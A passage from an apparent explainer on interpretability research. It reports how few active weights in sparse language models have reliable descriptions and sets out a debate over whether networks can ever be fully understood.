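Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim note that most of the parameters in a sparse model have an explanation if one counts the zeros, which do nothing. But in the best case, only 15% of the weights that do something have a reliable description. Among weights with a large effect, the share was roughly a quarter. The descriptions could refer only to nearby tokens, so weights with a clear but more complex role may have failed the test. Even a correct description covers only when a weight matters, not what it computes. All the new samples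 also came from the same distribution as the original text.

Researchers disagree about how far this work can go. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a post by one of the researchers behind the weight-sparse models, argues that the field should still aim to understand networks fully. It compares the new circuits, with about half a dozen attention channels and neurons, to a well-known circuit from 2022 with over two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each. It also concedes that every current technique scores zero on the strictest measures of interpretability proposed so far. A reply to the post objects that full understanding is unattainable, because answering even one question about a model with certainty requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model changes the answer.
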